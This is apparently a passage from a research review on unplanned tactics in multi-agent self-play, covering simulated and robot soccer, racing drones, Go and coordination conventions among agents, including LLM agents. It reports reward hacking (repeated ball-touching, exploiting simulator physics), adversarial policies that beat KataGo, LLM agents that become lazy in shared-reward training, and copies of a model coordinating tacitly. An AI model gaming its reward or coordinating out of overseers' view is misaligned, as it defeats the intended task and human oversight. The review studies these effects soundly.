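| Effect of moving the ball, compared with moving an opponent | 700 times as large | About 10 times |
| Score for kicking towards the teammate's side in a set test | Below 50% | 60% |
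| Correlation between expected scoring and the ball going to the teammate | Negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |

By the end, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those travelled more than 10 metres. The receivers also stood in better places, as measured by off-ball scoring opportunity, which comes from the analysis of human soccer and combines the chance that a pass reaches a spot with the chance of scoring from there. This measure rose substantially, although no reward depended on it.

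The rewards helped somewhat with spacing because, as with the robots of Su and colleagues, only the teammate closest to the ball earned a reward for running towards it. That rule can't be the whole explanation, since the players crowded the ball for a day under it. The 2019 players are still better evidence that competition teaches spacing, because they spread out even though every one of them earned a reward for approaching the ball.

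In a separate set of runs, Liu and colleagues also rewarded teamwork directly, with one reward for kicking towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These players performed worse overall than those trained without the extra rewards, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The researchers suggest that the rewards conflicted, and that a population of 16 was too small to find good weights for all of them.

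The humanoid results are in one respect harder to interpret than those from 2019, when a player's teammate was a random member of the population. Each humanoid always played alongside a copy of itself, so its sense of where the teammate would run could be a convention that fails with any other partner. A cross-play test, which pairs agents from separate training runs, would settle this, but the paper reports none.

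### Passing or good spacing?

Two simple rules could explain much of this behaviour without deliberate passing. If the player closest to the ball kicks it towards the goal while the other stays away and runs upfield, the ball will often reach the second player. The researchers will count this as a pass, even though the kicker paid no attention to its teammate.

Most of the measures cannot distinguish such a team from one that passes. A team following the two rules would score better on division of labour, number of long passes and position of the receiver. Even the counterfactual test would give a positive result, because a player needs its teammate's position to work out which of them is closer to the ball. The 2019 study averaged this test over every step of play, and the humanoid study applied it only to the first step of a match. Neither applied it specifically to the moment of the kick.

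The trials that start with one player on the ball are more useful, because moving the teammate from one side to the other should not affect a kicker that ignores it. But some of the recorded passes are evidently accidental. In the 2019 trials, the early agent always tried to dribble, yet 31 passes were recorded with the teammate on one side.

The later totals are stronger evidence that the kicker was adjusting to its partner. If it ignored its teammate, it would send the ball left in some fixed share of trials. If that share were 70%, it could make at most 70 passes in 100 trials to a teammate on the left and 30 to one on the right. Whatever the share, the two figures would add up to at most 100. The trained agent's figures were 76 and 56, which add up to 132. This isn't conclusive, because a single trial can contain two passes and the teammate can run across to collect a stray ball.

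The humanoid study recorded only whether the kick went towards the teammate's side, which avoided the problem of counting passes. The final score of 60% is modest, since a player kicking at random would score 50%. It may understate the effect, because a trial counted as half a success if a defender touched the ball first or the kick went backwards. If half of the trials ended that way, 70% of the remaining kicks would have gone towards the teammate's side.

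The change in the agents' value estimates, which reflect expected scoring, is further evidence. Early in training, these estimates were lower when the ball travelled towards the teammate, but by the end they were higher. The agents had learned that it is valuable for a teammate to have the ball, which the two simple rules do not require.

The players probably pass on purpose some of the time, and good spacing probably explains many of their other passes. Researchers could tell the two kinds of pass apart by hiding the teammate from only the kicker and measuring how far the number of passes falls.

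### Chasing the wrong reward

Small rewards added to help agents start learning can also lead them to play badly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an early soccer program that earned reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. This was reward hacking by a single player and involved no coordination. The designers clearly didn't want this behavior, and presumably didn't predict it, since they had meant the reward to help.

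If a touch earns 1 point and a goal earns 10, eleven quick touches earn more than a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add guiding rewards without creating this incentive. The designer assigns every situation s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor for delayed rewards. Suppose being at the ball has value 1 and being away from it has value 0. Stepping up to the ball earns γ. Stepping away loses 1, but this happens one step later, so the discounted loss is also γ and the player gains nothing by repeating the round trip.

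One of the rewards for the 2019 soccer players had the same flaw as the ball-touching program's reward. Players earned points for moving towards the ball and lost none for moving away, so a player could in principle have earned points by running back and forth all match. Liu and colleagues knew that their small rewards "would induce degenerate behaviors if badly scaled". They relied on match results to lower the weights on these rewards, which seems to have worked.

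Some humanoid players trained without the practice drills found other poor solutions. In two of three runs, they crossed the pitch by rolling on the ground. In the third, they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands, which the simulator's rules allowed. These unwanted habits were also ineffective, and the players lost to those that had done the drills.

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the small rewards stay in place. The researchers trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in one-against-one contests, including sumo wrestling, a penalty shoot-out, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The winner gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. At first, the agents also earned points for actions such as standing and moving forward, but the researchers reduced these to zero, typically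 within the first 10–15% of training.

Agents trained through self-play developed tactics that their rewards did not specify. A blocker learned to raise its hand, and the runner learned to duck under it. A sumo wrestler at the edge of the ring stepped aside when its opponent charged. A penalty kicker darted left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the defender.

When the researchers kept the small rewards throughout training, the agents learned much less interesting behaviour. Sumo wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. Defenders in the shoot-out stayed on their feet but did not defend. Kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a normally trained defender stopped them easily. This is good evidence that competition, not the small rewards, taught the more interesting skills.

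Bansal and colleagues hoped competition would produce complex behaviour, and they do not say that any particular tactic surprised them. They also shaped some of the behaviour by giving the defender an extra 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for standing at the end, because this produced more realistic-looking defending. The tactics also depended partly on luck, as different random starting points often led to somewhat different behaviour.

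### Winning by falling over

Bansal and colleagues released their trained agents, and other researchers soon found a serious weakness in them. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze one of these agents, the victim, and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. The opponent had no access to the internals of the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

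In the blocking game, the new opponent falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner should be able to walk past it but fails to reach the line. The opponent wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's real position from the victim and showed the victim a fixed, ordinary one instead. They did not retrain either side.

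| Share of games the blocker wins | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Blocker trained against this runner | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker, but against the fallen one it goes from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory. The fallen blocker therefore wins because of what the runner sees, not because it gets in the way. Unusual behavior alone does not explain the effect, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

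The trick was less reliable in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. There the new opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Further training protected a victim against the particular opponent it had met, but the researchers could then train another opponent that beat the retrained victim. In the blocking game, this second opponent, unlike the first, physically got in the way.

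Gleave and colleagues were looking for such opponents, so they did not find them by accident, though they did call the kneeling wrestler's success surprising. The weakness is plainly unwanted for anyone relying on the victim. The opponent's tactic is an exploit and involves no teamwork, but it matters for team games because an agent's wins in self-play come only against the kinds of behaviour that appeared in training. The victims had trained against many past versions of their opponents, but apparently none of those had learned to win by lying down.

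### Larger teams

Two-player teams can do little more than pass and spread out. A team of eleven could also hold a formation, and Liu and colleagues expected that larger teams might develop more sophisticated tactics. Later work has not yet shown larger teams learning such tactics from a simple reward for scoring goals.

*R2D-RL* (2026) sets up eleven-a-side matches in the simulator of the RoboCup 2D league, a long-running competition for soccer programs. Its agents play against an existing team program, HELIOS-base, rather than copies of themselves. In one recorded game, the agents win the ball, pass it and move it upfield. In another, the players near the ball respond to the play, but some of those further away keep running in fixed directions, and the team has no coherent shape. The benchmark's training runs last 30 million steps, compared with 80 billion in the humanoid study. The two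 kinds of step are not equivalent, but the training is so short that the missing formation is weak evidence of what such agents could eventually learn.

Others have reached a higher standard in Google Research Football, a video-game-like simulator, by giving the agents more help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that most earlier work there used small scenarios, such as three attackers against one defender. It identifies TiZero as the first system whose makers claim to have mastered the full eleven-a-side game from scratch. TiZero trained for 45 days using a large amount of computing power. It combined self-play with a hand-made sequence of practice situations, additional reward terms, extra information about the game and a filter on which actions the players could choose. This guidance makes it hard to tell which parts of the team's play come from competition.

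*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and makes team shape an explicit goal. It uses a model that interprets images and text to judge what a team should learn next to play more like humans, in scenarios that include full eleven-a-side soccer. In one example, the model's output is "Correct formation". Any formation that agents learn this way is intended coordination, unlike the spacing of the 2019 players.

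## Do these tactics appear on real robots?

Physical robots trained by self-play have passed to a teammate, blocked a rival and avoided collisions in a crowd. Most of these results come from teams of one or two. The largest teams on real pitches, with eleven humanoid robots a side, follow tactics written by hand.

### From simulator to hardware

Robots are slow to train and easy to break, so researchers usually train the policy in a simulator and then run it on the robot without further training. Real sensors replace the simulator as the source of observations. If the policy works, researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

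No simulator matches reality exactly, so designers vary its settings during training to stop a policy from relying on one set of values. This method is called domain randomisation. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) varied the mass of their simulated racing drones by up to 5% and the thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10%. They also delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds. A memorised sequence of commands would fail, so the drones had to learn to correct their course as they flew.

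Domain randomisation doesn't help with an error that every version of the simulator shares. Box surfing in hide-and-seek would have worked with slightly heavier or lighter boxes, because the faulty force was always there. A real robot that tried it would not move. Passing around a defender depends on where the robots are and how fast they move. Suppose a pass takes 1.5 seconds and the defender needs 2 seconds to cut it off. If the real ball rolls more slowly and takes 1.7 seconds, the pass still arrives, but it would fail if the original margin were only 0.1 seconds.

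Tactics that need false physics therefore fail on real robots, but tactics that exploit the rules or an opponent can still work. In a one-against-one game on a real pitch, a robot trained by Su and colleagues scored by bouncing the ball off a wall. The tactic carried over from simulation because a real wall returns a ball much as a simulated one does.

Simulators can also leave out physical effects such as downwash, the air a drone pushes downwards, which disturbs any drone flying below it. Without downwash, a simulated drone can fly just beneath a rival undisturbed. Geles and colleagues added an approximate model of downwash and tested its effect with two drones circling, one half a metre above the other. A lower drone trained without downwash struggled to hold its altitude behind the upper one, while one trained with downwash sped up and got ahead of the disturbed air.

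Teams also face a timing problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained small robot vehicles to build structures from blocks and ramps, either together or in two competing teams. In the training simulator, all the robots finished each action at the same moment, but real robots take longer over some moves than others, so one may arrive for a block that its teammate hasn't yet put down.

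To measure the effect, the researchers moved the trained robots to a second simulator with realistic timing. The robots' success rate fell from 97% to 47% on a shared building task and from 73% to 43% in the competition. The researchers then recorded the unfamiliar situations that arose and started new training games from them. Together with domain randomisation, this raised the rates to 77% and 67%. Both environments were simulated, but the results suggest that a team can fail on hardware even if each robot carries out its actions correctly.

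### Passing between four-legged robots

Su and colleagues moved their two-against-one soccer game to a 10-by-8-metre pitch with three Unitree Go1 robots. Each robot used a laser scanner to locate the ball and itself, and ran its policy on an onboard computer.

The researchers also trained a single network to control the joints directly, to test whether it helps to train walking, dribbling and kicking separately. In 1,000 simulated games against an opponent that never moved, the robots with separately trained skills won 98.3% and the single network won 37.5%. This is good evidence that training the skills separately helps a robot control the ball, but playing against a motionless opponent doesn't test teamwork.

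The skills also affect which tactics the robots can discover. Without the kicking skill, the robots in some training runs never found a way to score. The researchers originally included a fourth skill, receiving the ball, but the robots always stopped using it as training went on, because it was quicker to dribble or kick the ball while it was still rolling than to stop it and turn round. The researchers then removed the skill.

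In one game with physical robots, the attackers scored by passing around the ball-chasing defender. In another, a trained defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked. The researchers also replaced one attacker with a human, and the remaining robot passed to the human, who scored. This suggests that the robots' passing doesn't depend entirely on a convention only they share, although the human may have done most of the adapting.

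These were selected games, and Su and colleagues give no success rate for passing on hardware. Two of the more impressive tactics appeared only in simulation: choosing between a pass and a solo run depending on the defender, and blocking the defender's path for a teammate. In a third simulated tactic, one attacker waited with the ball until the defender came close while its teammate moved into position for the pass.

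The simulated results also depended on where the robots started. Against the ball-chasing defender, the attackers won 89% of games from their usual positions, but 69% from positions they had not encountered in training.

Besides the three skills, the designers built in a safety rule that stops a robot from walking into another robot. This rule probably makes blocking more effective, because a defender can't push past an attacker that stands in its way. If so, blocking depends partly on a rule the designers wrote. It could still work on real robots, because the rule applies on the real pitch as well as in training.

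### Blocking and avoidance in drone races

Drone races test whether competitive tactics survive at much higher speeds. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones, each weighing 32 grams, to race each other. Geles and colleagues raced up to four larger drones at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. Both groups report that tactics emerged, but they set very different rewards:

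| What the drone does | Pasumarti and colleagues | Geles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gets closer to the next gate | No reward | +1 per metre |
| Passes a gate | +10 if ahead, +5 if behind | No reward |
| Leads the race | +50 for completing a lap first | +0.01 per step in first place, falling to +0.0025 in last place of four |
| Flies close to a rival | No penalty | Penalty within 20 centimetres |
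| Crashes | −2, or −0.1 for a lesser contact | At least −1, and usually the end of the race |
| Turns fast | Small penalty | Small penalty |

In the first study, the rewards include no terms for speed, overtaking or blocking, but they strongly favor the leader. On the more complex of the two tracks, which has six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points and one that trails earns 30, a difference of 80 points a lap. A drone also isn't penalized for causing its rival to crash.

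These numbers also explain why the drones flew more cautiously once their rival had crashed. The remaining drone could no longer lose the lead, so flying fast gained it little and risked all its future points. Speed at the final gate was 8.3 metres per second when the rival was still flying and 5.4 when it had crashed. Average speed fell less, from 5.9 to 5.3.

The evidence for blocking by real drones is one manoeuvre in a race. The leading drone took a wide line into a gate, which forced its rival to the outside and into the gate's frame. Pasumarti and colleagues interpret this as defending a narrow lead, but the drone might have flown wide because it was going fast. They compare the manoeuvre with a flight against a crashed rival, but the two flights differ in speed as well as in the rival's position. A stronger test would start the same situation many times in simulation, move the rival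 to one side or the other, and check whether the leader moves to cut it off.

The competitive policy also transferred to hardware better than one trained alone to make quick progress towards each gate. The gap between its simulated and real speeds was 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the other policy, and it crashed less often. But it did badly against one unfamiliar opponent, a policy that flew erratically on real hardware and lost to all its other opponents. All three of their races ended in draws because the competitive drone crashed, twice while clearly ahead and once in the rush to the first gate. A policy that transfers well to hardware can still fail because another agent behaves in a way it didn't encounter in training.

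In the second study, the designers used penalties to train avoidance directly. Geles and colleagues describe safe behaviour as arising "without explicit safety constraints", which is true only in the sense that no rule forbade a dangerous move. The penalties did not specify how to avoid a collision. The drones learned to anticipate collisions: the penalty for closeness applies only within 20 centimetres, but their value estimates were low well ahead of a moving rival, along the path it was about to take.

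Blocking is less well supported. The paper lists it among the learned behaviours but gives no count of how often it happened. The rewards also gave the drones little reason to slow down and hold up a rival. A three-lap race covers 225 metres and takes about 16 seconds, or 800 steps. Staying first instead of last throughout earns an extra 800 × 0.0075 = 6 points, while completing the course earns roughly 225.

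The reduction in collisions was measured in simulation. In league play, the main policy trained against opponents drawn from its own past versions and 20 other policies. In races with one to eight copies of the same policy, the league-trained drones crashed 23% of the time on average, compared with 78% for drones trained alone. This is a fall of about 70%, which the paper summarises as more than half.

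On hardware, the league-trained drones finished every race with two or three drones, and completed an average of 91% of the course with four. There were only three races for each number of drones, and no physical races with the policies trained alone for comparison. In four races between three league-trained drones and a human champion, the drones completed 92% of the course on average and the human 58%.

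In one simulated comparison, four drones with separate networks trained together, settled on compatible racing lines and almost never collided. When each drone then raced against copies of itself, average completion of the course fell to about 60%. The drones had avoided collisions through a convention that worked only within the original group, though no reward specified which drone should take which line. An observer who saw only the original four would have judged them very safe.

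### Larger teams and other games

In *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025), three wheeled robots chased three others around a small arena. The paper reports that complex pursuit and evasion carried over from simulation without retraining. In the arena's own simulator, the pursuers cornered the evaders. The arena imposes safety controls that researchers cannot change, so the learned policies did not entirely determine how the robots moved.

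Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, addressed conventions that fail with new partners by training pursuers with an expanding variety of teammates and surroundings. The resulting policies worked on real drones and four-legged robots alongside teammates that were not part of their training. The researchers planned this cooperation, but the result suggests that robots can learn teamwork that doesn't depend on a fixed group.

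The clearest example of an unplanned team tactic in another sport has so far appeared only in simulation. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated teams of three drones. They first taught the drones separate skills, including a pass to a setter, a set to an attacker and an attack over the net. At first the teams always used these three touches in order. After further training of the skills and strategy together, the setter sometimes used what human players call a dump, sending the ball straight over the net while the attacker stayed out of the way.

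The reward included points for winning and for each hit. A dump uses one fewer hit, so the drones probably learned it because it helped them win. However, a single network chose the skills for all three drones, so they were not coordinating as agents that decide separately. On hardware, the researchers tested only single-drone skills. One drone served successfully, and another policy kept a ball in the air for 29 bounces in a row. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also reports coordinated interceptions only in simulation.

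Many other results on physical robots come from one-on-one contests. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) had one small drone chase another in 42 real flights. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the pursuit and evasion policies onboard separate drones and observed flanking.

In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) used self-play to teach a humanoid robot where to aim in table tennis. In simulation, the learned strategy won 73% of points against a player that had the same strokes but always aimed away from its opponent. The real robot then played full games against a recreational human player. These studies show that competitive tactics can work on hardware, but they provide no evidence about teamwork.

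Humanoid soccer has much larger teams, but people design the teamwork. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that won every competition it entered in 2026 and took part in the first eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots. Its robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning. The programmers wrote the formations, the rules for assigning positions and the method for choosing a pass.

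That method resembles what the attackers in the opening toy example learned from rewards. For each teammate, the robot with the ball multiplies the estimated chance that a pass arrives by the chance that the teammate then scores. It passes if the best result is higher than its own chance of scoring. The programmers also reserved the formation place of any robot chasing the ball, so that no teammate fills it. Hasselbring and colleagues explain that this spreads the players out, which passing requires. The simulated soccer players learned similar spacing through competition.

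Humanoids can also use learned alternatives to hand-written tactics, but these are less advanced. The robot in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) learned to find and kick the ball, but not to pass to teammates or divide roles with them.

### Unwanted coordination on hardware

None of these studies reports physical robots on a team coordinating in a way that was both unplanned and unwanted. The drone that forced its rival into a gate comes closest to unwanted behaviour, since engineers would regard this as a serious fault in most other settings. But the two drones were opponents, so they were not coordinating, and the researchers had hoped to see blocking. The racing lines that worked only within one group were coordinated and had an unwanted weakness, but that result came from simulation.

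This absence is weak evidence that physical teams are safe from the problem. Researchers see most strange behaviour in the simulator and can fix it before any robot moves. They also choose which policies to deploy. Pasumarti and colleagues, for example, kept the better of their two trained drones and discarded the other. Researchers can also restrict what the robots are able to do, as Zhao and colleagues did when they blocked actions that were impossible or dangerous for their building robots, along with some that were only unhelpful.

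There were also few physical trials. If a team misbehaved in one race out of five, three races would include no misbehavior about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With only two robots on a team, there are few ways for a subgroup to work together against the rest.

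## Why does self-play produce tactics that nobody planned?

The designers of a self-play system write the rules and the reward, but training produces the opponents and teammates. Much of what an agent learns is a response to these other agents, which keep changing. Shared rewards, very long training and chance also lead to tactics that nobody planned.

### Each adaptation changes the problem

An agent's expected reward depends on everyone's policy. For agent i it is

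Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ]

where πᵢ is the agent's own policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the others, and E is the average over games played with those policies. Learning changes πᵢ to raise Jᵢ, but meanwhile the other agents are changing π₋ᵢ. The reward rule stays the same, while the policy that earns the most reward may not. In the toy soccer game, for example, passing stops being the better choice once the defenders cover it in more than 4 attacks out of 11.

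Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call such a change a challenge, so an autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges. They illustrate this with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent whose white stones get in the way makes it one of the deepest games people play.

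An agent learning by trial and error usually has to give up some reward to try new things. In an autocurriculum, the other agents change, so an agent can meet new situations while always doing what currently seems best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers had to deal with forts because the hiders had started building them. Teammates create challenges too. Once one player learns to pass, the other gains more from being in a good position.

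Leibo and colleagues draw on examples from biology and earlier games, and report no new experiments. The hide-and-seek study, published later the same year, is better evidence for their argument. Leibo and colleagues also warn that an autocurriculum may stop producing anything new.

### Shared rewards and credit

The passing example follows a general rule. If an action lowers an agent's own chance of scoring by c and raises its teammate's by b, it increases the expected team reward whenever b is larger than c. This applies to any help the game allows, such as blocking a defender, whether or not the designers thought of it.

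A team reward doesn't show who earned it. If two agents receive 1 point, the first may have contributed all, half or none of it. *COSAC* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents that act in turn, calls this division of credit "underdetermined". An agent that happened to stand still while its teammate scored becomes slightly more likely to stand still next time. Over many games such errors tend to average out, but this takes longer in larger teams, where most of the reward has little to do with any one agent.

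Some errors persist, such as the "lazy agent" problem described by Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, in which one agent learns a useful policy and the other learns to stay out of its way. Their example is a soccer team with one better scorer. Suppose this player scores from 30% of its shots and its teammate from 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the ball to the stronger one, the team scores 0.20 fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. It then gets no practice, even if practice would have raised its success rate to 40%. The team is stuck with a poor solution, though someone watching might see a sensible division of labour between a striker and a supporting player.

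Sunehag and colleagues reduced the problem by estimating the team's expected reward as a sum of parts, one for each agent. Each part depends only on what that agent has observed and done. In two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than a single central controller or two agents learning independently. But a plain sum can't represent the fact that a pass is valuable only if the teammate runs to receive it.

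The lazy agent problem also occurs in language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which one agent planned how to solve a maths problem and the other worked through the steps. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the first had written.

They traced part of the cause to a detail of the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns to keep long conversations from counting too much. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem.

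Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. A difference of three problems is weak evidence that laziness did harm. There is better evidence that the second agent became lazy. The researchers measured how much each agent's messages affected the next message, and the second agent's influence fell well below the first's. Nobody wanted this pattern, which came partly from a term in the formula unrelated to the task.

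### Rare accidents in long training

If a useful accident happens once in a million games, a designer who tests the simulator for a thousand games has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. In the 380 million games that came before box surfing, it would happen about 380 times. If the accident raises the reward, the learning algorithm can make it more common, whether or not the designers had it in mind.

Even very long training doesn't find every tactic. One that requires five unusual steps, each taken by chance in one game out of 100, would occur once in ten billion games. The autocurriculum can make such a tactic more likely by making some of the steps routine. For example, the seekers had learned to use ramps before they discovered box surfing. If only two of the five steps still depend on chance, the tactic would occur once in 10,000 games.

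Team tactics are harder to discover than individual ones because several agents may have to find their parts by chance at the same time. If two agents each do their part independently in one game out of 1,000, both do so in one game out of a million.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar cases from programs that improve by simulated evolution. It points out that researchers often don't know about the bugs in their simulators, so tactics that exploit those bugs surprise them "almost by definition". In one case, after the researchers fixed such bugs, the simulated creatures evolved many other interesting ways of moving, this time without breaking the laws of physics.

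### Strategies that go in circles

Strategies form a cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version can go round such a cycle forever, like the two sides in the toy soccer game. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". The tactics researchers report may then depend on when they stopped training.

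*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, hypothetical players use the pattern of their early stones to tell each other which strategy, from a numbered list, they are following. While either side can still win, both look up the two numbers in a fixed table and let the player named there win. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one enormous cycle. Even noughts and crosses allows a list of 47 strategies.

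Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, to matter much less among very strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a cycle that includes a very strong player. They trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that had learned Go through self-play and plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, yet it loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, whose own self-play had not removed the weakness.

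Pools of past opponents make cycles less likely. Suppose a pool contains A, B and C, and a new policy can join only if it beats all three. None of the three qualifies, so training has to find a fourth strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a method of this kind makes progress if the pool is at least as large as the group of similarly strong strategies that its weakest members belong to. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), a starting pool of 50 was large enough. Real training systems usually have a weaker requirement and reward a good average result against the pool. This still pushes agents to find tactics that work against many old ones at once, so using a pool to prevent cycles can also produce tactics that nobody planned.

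### Left or right?

Unplanned behaviour can arise without competition. Suppose two agents each choose left or right without communicating, and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the first goes left with probability p and the second with probability q, their expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Raising p changes this score at a rate of 2q − 1, so the first agent should go left more often if the second goes left more than half the time.

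If random starting values give both agents a 0.51 probability of going left, each gains by going left slightly more often. That gives the other a stronger reason to do the same, until both always go left. If they had started at 0.49, both would have ended up going right.

Each pair scores 1 after training. Pairs with one agent from each of two separate training runs score 0.5 on average, because the two runs have an even chance of having settled on the same side. This difference of 0.5 is the self-play–cross-play gap. Researchers use it to judge whether separately trained policies are compatible, as *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains.

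Always going left is a convention in the sense the philosopher David Lewis defined in 1969. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) summarises his definition as "a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives". The convention sustains itself because neither agent gains by switching alone.

Such conventions can fail with a new partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested them in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and can exchange a limited number of hints. Agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with separately trained ones. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second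 card".

Their remedy, called Other-Play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game, such as the card colours in Hanabi, differently for each player. A private code that gives each colour its own meaning therefore fails during training. The paper demonstrates this with a game of ten levers, in which players score only if they both choose the same lever. Nine of the levers earn 1 point and the tenth earns 0.9. Players trained by ordinary self-play settle on one of the nine, so players from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. With relabelling, players cannot tell the nine levers apart, so their best choice is the 0.9 lever.

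In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, they scored 22.07 with Other-Play and 17.65 without it. In a small test, 20 people from a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play agent.

Other-Play needs the options to differ in more than their labels. In the left-right game, relabelling swaps the sides half the time, so every policy scores 0.5. A related weakness, shown by Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, is that several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's own standard, so separate runs may settle on different ones.

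Training with varied partners is another possible remedy, but the results are mixed. The racing drones that had trained only as a fixed group did badly against copies of themselves. When Geles and colleagues raced four copies of a policy that had trained against its own past versions, the drones completed about 90% of the course. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents, but separately trained partners still scored poorly together.

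The newest results come from coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each agent two hours to write a program that would play a cooperative game with unknown partners. The agents worked separately from differently worded instructions, and during development they could only test their own programs. One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players prepare meals together. These are the average scores in one of its kitchens:

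| Method | With its own partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. But when the researchers asked only for the highest score with the program's own partner, scores with other partners fell further behind, and the gap was larger for more capable models. A more capable agent can therefore avoid private conventions when asked to, but it is also better at exploiting them when scoring high with its usual partner is its only aim.

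### Why copies of one model can match

Two copies of a model can coordinate without communicating, training together or even knowing about each other, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. If a model chooses left over right with probability p, two copies choosing independently will match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 90%.

Different models can also choose the same option because it stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve many coordination problems this way, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Similar training data could make similar options stand out to different models. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may have helped their coding agents, but memorised solutions are unlikely to fully explain the agents' coordination. GPT-6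 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the agents' programs also worked together in two new ones.

Sharing a model isn't always enough for agents to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models in a signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off as a signal. The other guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. If c is the probability that both players use the same code, signalling gains 10c − 10(1 − c) points on average, which is better than revealing only if c is above 75%.

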